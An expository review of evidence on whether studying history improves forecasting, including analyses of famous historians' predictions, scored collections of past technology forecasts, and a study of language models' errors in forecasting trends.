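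Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining team members' answers. Including each person's first forecast as well as the revised one improved the team's score by 0.0066, more than any other approach they compared. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about the actual outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019. This may mean that the people best at judging what happened aren't necessarily the best at judging what would have happened, but differences this small could easily be luck. All the teams used the same method, so the comparison can't show whether that method produced better lessons than ordinary discussion.

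Tetlock calls it a leap of faith to assume that people who reason well about the games' simulated worlds will reason better about the real one. He says the ultimate test would be whether they did better when they returned to real questions, and there is no published sign that anyone has run that test.

Researchers have since used the idea to test AI systems. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copy a saved game of Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and continue play to see what follows. They also asked ten people ordinary forecasting questions about the game. The group's average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, though ten people are too few to say much about human ability.

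### When experience can be trusted

Some people do learn reliably from experience. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make quick and accurate decisions. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to find out why their views of experts differed and agreed on two requirements for such learning. The environment must contain regular patterns, so that similar signs tend to precede similar results, and people must have the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

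Nurses on wards for premature babies can meet both requirements because they see many babies, the signs of infection are fairly regular, and tests soon show whether a suspicion was right. Someone who picks shares or predicts politics many years ahead meets neither very well. Kahneman and Klein add that people can feel equally confident whether or not the requirements are met, so confidence is a poor sign of skill.

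Their paper concerns quick intuitions, and a person who reasons slowly from past cases may be able to learn more from a less regular environment. But readers of history get very little feedback, since someone can read about fifty inventions without ever making a prediction that could turn out wrong. The Good Judgment volunteers, by contrast, made an average of 121 forecasts each over two years and saw their scores as each question closed, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, written by members of the project. The project's members credit this with some of their success, though untrained volunteers who returned for a second year did no better than newcomers.

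Aviation shows that experience can be a reliable guide to one part of a technology and an unreliable guide to the whole. An Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the probes that measured its airspeed and the crew failed to correct a stall. Tetlock says that investigators can explain such crashes superbly but can't come close to predicting them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that investigators can usefully predict that planes with better probes will crash less often. His objection is a good one, because engineers can test a probe in a laboratory as many times as they like, so the lesson does not depend on a single crash.

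A company can learn how a new battery wears out by charging and discharging it thousands of times. But people may face a question like whether the battery will replace petrol engines only once or twice in a century, and the answer comes decades later. Past cases can still help, but nobody has had enough practice with such questions to judge those cases reliably.

In their 2005 paper, *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*, Giovanni Gavetti, Daniel Levinthal and Jan Rivkin used a computer simulation to ask what sort of experience would help managers entering an industry they have never seen. Success in the simulation depends on many choices that affect one another, so a manager can't work out the best combination, and improving one choice at a time often leads to a dead end. Instead, each manager picks a few visible features of the new industry, finds the industry in her past that best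 matches those features, copies its broad policies, and adjusts from there.

After a certain point, managers gained little from more experience of the same industries, but they kept improving as they gained experience of more industries. This is probably the best theoretical argument for broad case knowledge, but neither kind of experience helped unless managers paid attention to the features that separated similar industries from different ones. Managers who stuck too strictly to the policies they copied also did worse.

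In Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin's model, industries that share the right features reward similar policies. That assumption may not hold for a strictly unprecedented technology. The right features are also hard to identify, as Goodwin and colleagues found when they tried to match new electronics with similar older products.

### Growth that stops

A person who has learned a pattern from the past also has to judge when it will end. Experiments on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are informative here because the models are trained on far more history than anyone could read. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave as many as 30 models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of estimates of where it would go. They compared each model's accuracy with its general ability, measured by a score that combines many standard tests.

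One dataset covered weekly measles cases in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models were given the first 12 weeks of 1,339 outbreak seasons, each from a single state. More capable models made more accurate forecasts two weeks ahead (the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64) but less accurate forecasts 20 weeks ahead (−0.41), by which time most outbreaks had peaked and declined.

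Merrill and colleagues then made up 50 epidemics that grew at an accelerating rate until a public-health measure reversed them. More capable models did worse on these too (−0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better (0.61). The problem was therefore accelerating growth combined with a sudden change, not the change alone. More capable models were better at spotting the growth and raised their highest estimates to follow it, so they were much further off when it stopped. The same happened with Covid-19 cases, American house prices from 2005 and episodes of hyperinflation.

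Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

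Yes-or-no questions hid the failure in tests by Merrill and colleagues. When asked whether a quantity in a simulated game would pass a given level, more capable models did better (0.45), but when asked to predict the quantity itself far into the future, they did worse (−0.42). On a yes-or-no question, an estimate a thousand times too high is penalized no more than one that is slightly too high. Most forecasting tournaments for people use such questions, so they would probably miss the same error in a person who expected a new technology's growth to continue for far too long.

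Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken in them, so these series can't show how often models fail in this way. The measles data don't have that problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from November, also qualifies the finding. It tested 24 models, including several newer ones, on three kinds of simulation. More capable models forecast better overall, and they did better on the quantities in the games at every forecasting distance.

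Lee and colleagues also found that models' high estimates were usually too low. In 82% of seasons in the measles data, the true number of cases 20 weeks ahead was above an estimate that it should have exceeded at most a quarter of the time. Both findings could be right if the typical forecast was too low while a few were far too high. A few huge errors can dominate an average, and in Merrill and colleagues' measles test, five models were wrong by more than 100,000 cases on average. A person forecasting how fast people will adopt a new device faces the same choice as the models, since sales often accelerate for years before they level off.

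### Listing likenesses and differences

Neustadt and May expected officials to keep using analogies whatever anyone advised, so they proposed a routine to make the habit safer. An official first separates what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed. Whenever someone mentions a past case, the official lists its similarities to the present on one side of a page and its differences on the other. For Korea and Vietnam, the list of differences would have looked much like Ball's memorandum.

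The lists are most useful when they show which questions a case can help answer. For example, cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells in a factory, can be compared with margarine, the butter substitute invented in the nineteenth century. Both gave farmers a rival product, and some American states passed laws against each. But margarine was cheap from early on, while cultivated meat has been expensive to make. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to how farmers will lobby but a poor one to how quickly shoppers will switch. A structured-analogies forecast loses this distinction because it uses a single similarity rating for each case.

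One question in Neustadt and May's routine comes from the swine flu episode. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the committee that advised the government, asked what new evidence would justify moving from storing the vaccine to injecting it. Nobody gave him a proper answer. Neustadt and May recommend asking this about any plan, because people who have named the evidence that would change their minds are less likely to explain it away later.

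No one appears to have tested the routine in a controlled experiment. Green and Armstrong's experts listed likenesses and differences as one step in a longer procedure, so their results can't show what that step contributed. Tetlock reduced hindsight bias by asking people to consider alternatives, which is mildly encouraging, but that experiment measured how well people remembered old predictions. Neustadt and May had taught the routine to officials at Harvard for years, but their evidence is a series of episodes in which it would have raised the right doubts, and they knew how each one had ended when they chose it.

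## How good are historians' own predictions?

To find out whether studying history gives people foresight, researchers would need forecasts made by historians, and those are scarce. Many historians don't think forecasting is their job. The essay *The Lost Art of Thinking Historically* (2025) defends a historical sensibility that "makes no claim to predict the future". The historian Joan Scott, in *A Guesser in This Vale of Tears* (2025), asks her colleagues to explain how present politics came about and to question the terms people use to describe the past. Neither task produces forecasts that researchers could score. The historians in Tetlock's tournaments forecast about as well as other professionals, but they were answering questions he chose.

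### Predicting what the archives will show

Gill and colleagues, who include historians, political scientists and psychologists, Tetlock among them, proposed a way round this in the *American Historical Review* in December 2025. They want historians to make retrodictions, which are predictions about a past fact that the predictor does not yet know, and to check them when the evidence appears. Historians already make retrodictions without announcing it. One concluded, without direct evidence, that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Archives later showed that the debts, which Britain still hasn't paid, caused friction for decades.

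The simplest method Gill and colleagues suggest is for a historian to end an article by stating what the closed files will show and how confident she is. Two political scientists, Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth, did this in 2000 for the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War. She could also publish her predictions before she visits the archive, as many psychologists now do before they run an experiment. Anyone can also search old books for guesses that new documents can test, although such guesses are often vague and give no level of confidence. Gill and colleagues would like to test Eric Hobsbawm's guesses this way, because admirers and critics of this Marxist historian disagree about whether his theory helped him understand the past. He expected that historians would have to discard much of the writing on the Soviet Union once its archives opened.

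The most ambitious method is a retrodiction tournament. The organisers collect recently released documents, describe the background, and ask historians and others to predict what the documents contain. Because the organisers already know the answers, they can score everyone the same day, whereas some of Tetlock's forecasters had to wait 25 years for their scores.

Some historians object that the past is too irregular to predict and that lessons from one case will not transfer to another. Gill and colleagues reply that nobody knows this, because nobody has tested it, and that forecasting tournaments have found some people to be reliably better than others. Another objection is that historians already correct themselves when new documents appear, as Veronica Wedgwood did when she rewrote her 1935 biography of the Earl of Strafford about 25 years later. But such revisions are rare and seldom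 explain why the earlier guess went wrong. Historians may also fear being wrong in public, but they contradict one another's published claims all the time.

These replies are convincing, but skill at retrodiction might not carry over to forecasting. A historian guessing what a British minister wrote during the Suez crisis of 1956 can rule out most wrong answers because they know how the crisis ended, while someone judging a new technology doesn't know the outcome. Retrodiction would be most useful as practice, because it could give historians the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for learning. Historians could also practice on technology by predicting from newspapers and patents why a company had abandoned a product, and then reading the company's files.

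Gill and colleagues also ran a pilot project with nearly $12,000 from the US National Science Foundation. They planned to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt. The pilot ended in December 2025, but neither its public record nor the article includes any results. Even 300 retrodictions, split evenly, would leave only 100 for each subject, which is probably too few to show that one historian is better than another.

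### Amalrik and the end of the Soviet Union

Until such tests exist, the evidence consists of a few famous forecasts. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which predicted that it would not, and a London journal published it late that year. Amalrik had studied history at Moscow State University, which expelled him in 1963 after he refused to change a dissertation on the Vikings' role in early Russia. TIME's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future* summarised the sequence of events he expected, most of which can be checked.

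| Amalrik's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| China starts a war with the Soviet Union between 1975 and 1980 | No war |
| Moscow withdraws troops from Europe to fight it, and Eastern Europe breaks away | Eastern Europe broke away in 1989, with no such war |
| Germany reunites | It did, in 1990 |
| The regime falls between 1980 and 1985 | The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 |
| The republics form a loose federation, or the country falls into anarchy and ethnic hatred | Most republics joined a weak association of independent states, and several fought wars |

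Amalrik's 1969 forecast of the Soviet Union's collapse was remarkable for its time. TIME thought most observers would be stunned if the country collapsed within 15 years, and it collapsed after 22. Many Western specialists still considered the system stable in the early 1980s. But Amalrik got both the cause and the date wrong. He first thought of 1980 because it was a round number, then chose 1984 when a friend suggested it as an allusion to George Orwell's novel.

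Amalrik's score would depend on which date the scorer used. Suppose he had given a 90% chance that the Soviet Union would be gone by the end of 1984, and a sceptical professor had given 5%. On the two-sided Brier score, where lower is better, Amalrik would have scored 1.62 and the professor 0.005. If they had given the same figures for the end of 1994, Amalrik would have scored 0.02 and the professor 1.81.

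Amalrik's admirers have since argued that the Soviet war in Afghanistan did the damage he had expected from a war with China. That is a generous way to judge his forecast, because people can count almost any prediction as correct if they substitute a different event afterwards.

His success is also weak evidence about the value of historical study. He wrote that his essay was based "not on scholarly research but only on observation", and he had lived under the regime and spent time in Siberian exile. The historical pattern he did use misled him. Book World's *New Notes from Underground* (1970) noted that he expected a war with China to lead to revolution, as earlier wars had in Russia in 1905 and 1917.

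### Kennedy on American decline

Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, published *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* at the end of 1987. The book, which sold about two million copies, covers five centuries and ends with a chapter on the future. Kennedy argued that a country's military strength depends in the long run on its share of the world's production, and that leading powers tend to take on more commitments than their economies can support, a problem known as imperial overstretch.

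Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, compared Kennedy's forecasts with what happened over the next 13 years. Kennedy had written that production was already shifting from Russia, the United States and the European Economic Community to Japan and China, and he thought the Pacific region's rise was likely to continue. Nau, a political scientist, found that only the forecast about Russia had done well. The American economy had grown by an average of 3.6% a year from 1992 to 1999, while Japan had spent the 1990s in a slump, and Nau believed China's growth had slowed to 3% or 4%. Kennedy declined to reply and suggested judging his predictions after another decade or so.

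The delay helped him. China is now the world's second-largest economy, or the largest after adjusting for its lower prices. Japan's share of world output has fallen by more than half since 1987. Whether the United States' share has fallen depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, it produced more than a quarter of the world's output in 1987 and still does, but after adjusting for prices its share has fallen from a little over a fifth to about 15%.

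Kennedy gave no year by which America would decline, so readers have kept changing their minds about whether he was right. According to Michael Cox (2023), a scholar of international relations, critics thought events had refuted the book after the Soviet Union collapsed and the American economy boomed, but it seemed persuasive again after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the 2008 financial crisis. Kennedy's own emphasis shifted too. Kagan points out in *Not Fade Away* that Kennedy said in 2002 there had never been such a "disparity of power" as that between the United States and everyone else, but was writing about decline again a few years later.

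Kennedy's treatment of the Soviet Union is a better test because it was specific. He listed the country's economic problems at length but warned readers not to conclude that it was close to collapse. He wrote that no overextended multinational empire had ever withdrawn to its own ethnic territory until it lost a war between great powers or, like Britain after 1945, came out of one badly weakened. Four years later the Soviet Union dissolved without fighting such a war. Kennedy had chosen a sensible reference class and described it accurately, but the next case didn't fit the pattern. Amalrik had relied on much the same pattern, which is probably why he thought the collapse would require a war.

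In its introduction to Kennedy (2023), *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, the *New Statesman* credits his original book with foreseeing the Soviet collapse. Kennedy does not claim this in the essay. He admits that the book might have missed its moment if it had come out in 1991, and writes that it would be folly to claim to know where the next great change will happen.

### Lichtman's thirteen keys

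The American historian Allan Lichtman's forecasts are much easier to score, because elections have winners and dates. In 1981 he and Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who worked on predicting earthquakes, studied every presidential election from 1860 to 1980. They drew up 13 statements about the party in power, which Lichtman calls keys. One is that the economy is not in recession during the campaign, and another is that the party has avoided a major scandal. If six or more are false, Lichtman predicts that the party will lose the White House.

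In 1982, during a recession, Lichtman forecast that Ronald Reagan would win in 1984. He has made a forecast for every election since. In September 2024 he predicted that Kamala Harris would beat Donald Trump, counting three keys against her and two more that might still go against her. Trump won both the Electoral College and the popular vote.

Lichtman has been right in nine of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024. Before 2024 he claimed a perfect record, but only by changing what counted as a win. In 2000 he predicted Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and in 2016 he predicted Trump, who lost the popular vote but won the presidency. One of these two forecasts was wrong whether they are judged by the popular vote or by the presidency. Lichtman says he stopped forecasting the popular vote after 2000, but in an article published in October 2016 he still described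 the keys as predicting it.

Nine out of eleven is better than guessing, since someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 3% of the time. But choosing the leader in the final national polls would have picked the winner of the popular vote about as often. The advantage of the keys is that they can be used months earlier.

Lichtman gives no probabilities. If we treat each forecast as 100% certain, his average two-sided Brier score is 0.36. The same picks at 82% confidence would have earned a better score of 0.30, although he could not have known in advance to use 82%. Overconfidence worsened his score, as it did for many of Tetlock's experts.

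Lichtman's method is in one way a good model for using history, because he checks the same list of features across many past cases and predicts by a rule set in advance. But he chose the 13 keys because they fitted 31 elections whose results he knew, and with so many statements to choose from, some will fit by luck. Several keys also require personal judgement, such as whether a candidate is charismatic. Before the 2024 vote, the forecaster Nate Silver went through the same list and concluded that it favoured Trump.

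Afterwards Lichtman blamed the miss largely on disinformation, which he thought had stopped voters from judging the government's record. If so, the conditions behind the earlier elections had changed, and the keys did not show the change. Any method based on past cases could fail in the same way, even in a field with a comparable case every four years.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin began as a biologist studying animal populations and now looks for mathematical patterns in history. According to The Living Library's *Are there laws of history?*, he called for history to become "an analytical, and even a predictive, science" and named the new subject cliodynamics. At the start of 2010, the journal *Nature* published what The Guardian's *History as a giant data set* (2019) calls a dazzling picture of the decade ahead, and Turchin wrote to the editors to disagree.

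In his letter, published that February, he wrote that the next ten years were likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, more graduates with advanced degrees than good positions for them, and rising public debt. He added that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

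In the summer of 2020, protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol. Turchin and the sociologist Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in a 2020 paper in *PLOS ONE*. Using an international archive of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply over the decade in the United States, Britain and several other large western European countries.

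Turchin deserves a good deal of credit for naming the places, the decade and the direction of change when many people expected a calmer future. But he assessed the forecast's accuracy himself, and he had not specified in the letter how much instability would count or which measure he would use. A forecast that unrest will rise also has a fair chance of coming true by luck. Protests grew in many parts of the world in the 2010s, including places whose economies and universities were very different from America's, so the rise does not show that his explanation is correct. The pandemic probably contributed to the events of 2020, and his model did not include one.

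The 50-year rhythm is even weaker evidence. It rests on three peaks, and Turchin's own study of American political violence found no similar peak around 1820. In *Human Unpredictability Is Overrated*, he disputes a critic's view that human creativity rules out detailed, predictable arcs in the rise and fall of civilisations. His 2010 forecast supports him a little, but it covered only one decade, which is too short to settle a disagreement about patterns that span centuries.

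### Henry Adams and the pace of invention

None of these forecasts was about technology. The best-known historian to forecast technology was Henry Adams, who had taught medieval history at Harvard and written a nine-volume history covering the United States in the early 1800s. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography written in 1904, he estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He expected the growth to continue and predicted that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

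Ten doublings would have multiplied the world's power by about a thousand between 1900 and 2000. World energy use grew about tenfold, and machines became more efficient, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. Adams was right that people would have far more power and would face problems that earlier societies had never known, but those parts of his forecast are too vague to score.

He tried to be more exact in his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He divided history into phases and proposed that the length of each, in years, would be the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase, which he dated from 1600 to 1900, lasted 300 years. He took the square root of 300 to be about 17.5, so an electrical phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so a final phase would end in 1921, when human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities.

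Adams noticed that his prediction depended on the date he chose for the end of the mechanical phase. If that phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would take 20 years and about 4.5 years, and the sequence would end in about 2025. He had no good reason to prefer either date, and he had borrowed the rule from physics without showing that history followed it.

Adams's most impressive prediction came much earlier. In April 1862, 83 years before Hiroshima and a few weeks after the first battle between ironclad warships, he wrote to his brother that science might one day have the existence of mankind in its power, and "the human race commit suicide by blowing up the world". He was 24 and had not yet published any history. He had seen a new weapon make the world's wooden navies obsolete almost overnight and imagined where that might lead. Decades of historical work made his later forecasts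 more elaborate but no more accurate.

### Why these cases give no success rate

The number of these five men who were right means very little, because people remember a forecast when it was striking or when a striking event seemed to confirm it. Suppose 1,000 historians each publish one bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true. About 20 will seem to have foresight, and hardly anyone will remember the other 980.

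Forecasts of the Soviet Union's collapse show how a prediction can come true largely by luck. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1922 that the Soviet system could not last. In July 1941, after Germany invaded, the US Army's general staff told reporters to expect a Soviet collapse within weeks. Michel Garder, a French officer born in Russia, predicted in 1965 that the regime would fall by 1970. With so many forecasts spread over seventy years, one was likely to be fairly close to the actual date, 1991. The historian Walter Laqueur concluded in 1995 that the few who had foreseen the end had real insight into the regime's weaknesses but were right largely by luck.

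People who dismissed such forecasts were often reasoning well. When scholars discussed Garder's book in the late 1960s, the Yale political scientist Frederick Barghoorn objected that great revolutions are very rare and that successful political systems tend to adapt. He was taking the outside view and was right about 1970, but few people remember this because what Garder predicted didn't happen.

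The five men are also an odd sample of historians. Only Kennedy and Lichtman hold doctorates in history, and each of the five answered a different question, so we can't tell whose was harder. To get a real success rate, researchers would have to choose a body of writing in advance, such as every newspaper article by a historian in a given year. They would then extract all the predictions, including the dull ones, and compare them with predictions that economists or journalists made on the same subjects. Many would be too vague to use, and the researchers would need to report how many they threw out.

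### Knowing which events will matter

Perhaps historians are better at judging which current events are important than at predicting future ones. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can reliably make such judgments. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far, and argued that even this chronicler could not say which events later historians will find significant, because that depends on things that have not happened yet.

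*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on nearly two million messages that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, State Department historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of US foreign policy. The paper scored how important each message had seemed at the time, based on labels such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for the president.

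Messages that the historians had chosen usually had higher scores than those they had not. But the messages with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with the lowest. For 1979, the best use of the score picked out 770 messages, of which the historians had chosen only 17. That is about 2%, which is poor but still roughly forty times better than picking at random.

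Risi and colleagues then trained a computer program on the text and labels of messages from 1973 to 1978, and on which ones historians had later chosen. With these past cases to learn from, it did better. Historians had chosen 27 of the 200 messages it picked for 1979. Another 83 concerned the same subjects as those 27, so counting only the 27 may understate how well the program did.

The program's misses are more relevant to new technologies. One message it ranked near the bottom was about a review of the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people. Scholars now see that review as part of an important change in civil rights. The message was not secret, looked like routine administration, and resembled nothing else the historians had selected from those years. The program had learned what important messages usually look like, but none of its training examples was important in the way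 this one was.

Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that people suffer from "a kind of narcissism of the present". The study is weaker evidence for that than it sounds, because nobody asked the diplomats which events would matter. Connelly and his colleagues inferred the diplomats' opinions from the labels on their messages, and an official may mark a message secret to protect a source rather than because he thinks it is historic. The study also used one group of historians' choices as the standard, and other historians might have chosen differently.

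### The case for consulting historians

In *The History Manifesto* (2014), the historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage argue that their profession should help shape the future. They say that politicians and companies think only a few years ahead, and that historians since the 1970s have made the problem worse by writing narrow studies of short periods. If historians went back to covering centuries, with the help of large digital archives, they could show which present arrangements are recent and which alternatives people have already tried, and they could check the long-run claims of economists and climate scientists.

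Deborah Cohen and Peter Mandler replied to Guldi and Armitage in the *American Historical Review* in 2015. They sampled books that the journal had reviewed over many decades and found no retreat to short periods. They also doubted that books covering long periods have more influence on policy. Guldi and Armitage defended their argument in the same issue. The two sides disagreed mainly about what historians write and who reads it. Neither tested whether historians who study longer periods make better predictions, though Kennedy overestimated Japan despite having 500 years of evidence.

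In 2016 the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson, both members of the applied history movement, proposed that the US president have a council of historical advisers, similar to the Council of Economic Advisers. When a crisis began, the council would look for similar cases and report what had happened in them.

In a prominent example of such work, Allison identified 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 had ended in war. He took this as a warning about the United States and China. This is a real base rate, and he published his list so that others could dispute it. Critics replied that some of the cases do not fit his description and that he left out others that do. Even if the list were perfect, 16 cases are so few that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Most of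 the cases also predate nuclear weapons, which may have changed the rate entirely. Allison gave no date by which a war should have happened, so nobody can score his warning.

Moshik Temkin, a historian at Harvard, argued in the *New York Times* in 2017 that historians who supply quick comparisons for the news mislead people more than they help. He thought they should explain how a situation came about instead. Demand for comparisons has grown anyway. The writer Jay Caspian Kang, whom Noahpinion quotes, has called history the lingua franca of online political conversation.

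Supporters of applied history often mention Ben Bernanke, an economist who had studied the Great Depression for years and was running the US Federal Reserve when the 2008 financial crisis struck. He had concluded that the central bank made the Depression worse by letting banks fail and the money supply shrink, and he acted aggressively to avoid repeating that. But in March 2007 he had told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. His knowledge of the past helped him once the crisis had begun and he could see which earlier case it resembled, but it did not help him see the crisis coming.

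## How accurate were past forecasts of new technologies, and whose were best?

We can't calculate historians' success rate from famous predictions, because nobody kept a list of the ones that failed. For technology, researchers have avoided this problem by checking as many forecasts as they could from whole collections of old ones. They sorted the forecasts by method and subject but not by how much history the forecasters knew. Their results therefore help show whether extending past trends works better than asking experts, but are much less useful for judging whether broad reading helps.

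### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

Albright asked eight people with experience in science and industry to rate each forecast as "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5). About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and many uses for lasers. The worst were human hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosions for mining and excavation,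 and cheap missile defence.

Forecasts about computers and communication were right about 80% of the time, while those in the other eight fields were right less than half the time. Albright attributes this to a trend that forecasters could extrapolate, since this equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967. That seems right for computers, but the lack of a trend doesn't explain every failure. In 1962 the US government blasted a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert to test nuclear excavation. The explosion moved the earth as planned but also spread radioactive dust, and public opposition helped end the programme. Someone who knew how people had reacted to earlier dangerous technologies might have judged nuclear excavation better than an engineer.

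Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true (*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, 2016). If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their average two-sided Brier score would have been 0.90, worse than the 0.50 they would have earned by always answering 50%. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker, but even at 65% each they would have scored about 0.58, still worse than 0.50.

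### Trends and experts

A list from one book can't show which methods work best. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared methods across many documents. The project, part of a consultancy's work for the US Department of Defense, checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

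Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would pass if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones. Forecasts based on numerical data did better than those based on judgement. They concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that numerical methods were best for predicting when.

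In 2012 the consultancy enlarged the sample to 1,055 forecasts and again found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. It also tried to predict which forecasts would be right from features such as method and subject. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that this failed because accuracy seemed to depend partly on luck or on something the analysts had not recorded.

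Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of longer-term forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 predictions made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents, most of them published between 1964 and 1990. Only 128 concerned technology, and the rest covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy. Mullins applied the same 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

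| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Trend extrapolation's lead over expert opinion is less clear than it looks, because it partly reflects which documents the forecasts came from. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. All the forecasts that extended trends by judgement came from one NASA report. Half of the numerical-trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of city growth, and cities are probably easier to forecast than inventions. When the United Nations' food agency used numerical trends to forecast agriculture, only two of its ten forecasts were right.

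Mullins's data also contradict the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Excluding a few extreme cases, 52 of the 78 events predicted from numerical trends happened at some point, compared with 19 of the 58 that experts predicted. The RAND report's wording may account for some of the experts' errors. For example, it includes a forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although American troops had carried bazookas since 1942.

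In this sample, forecasts made more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as the shortest forecasts, made exactly ten years ahead (34%). The scoring rule favors long forecasts, since it allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that accuracy fell steeply as forecasts looked further ahead. The two samples covered different subjects, and perhaps slow changes such as population growth are easier to forecast far ahead than new devices are.

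Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time, but the experts' success rate was lower than that. She tested only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and a sample of about 60 forecasts is too small to show that. Her test therefore doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

None of these collections had a category for forecasts made by historical analogy, so they can't show whether analogy beats trends or experts. The closest scored evidence is the test on new electronics, where forecasters who borrowed growth rates from older products were off by about half of average annual sales. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that an expert can miss a solution that comes from a neighbouring field or from a technology built for another purpose. That is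 a good argument for broad case knowledge, but the scored collections can't test it because nobody recorded what the forecasters knew.

### Weapons for 2020

The most encouraging results come from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an army study group, and a war novel by an army intelligence officer.

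Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They gave a forecast a 1 if anyone in the world had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even as an experiment. Between four and ten of them scored each forecast, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving more weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap between information technology and everything else.

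Some of these forecasts were easier than a horizon of 20 years suggests. One was that a drone would carry a laser designator, a device that marks a target for a guided bomb. It came from a book that Kott and Perconti date to 1999, the year the US Air Force fitted Predator drones with designators for the war in Kosovo. The five sources also disagreed, so an army planner who read them all in 2000 would have had to choose between them. The novel and the magazine predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while the book predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have laser weapons.

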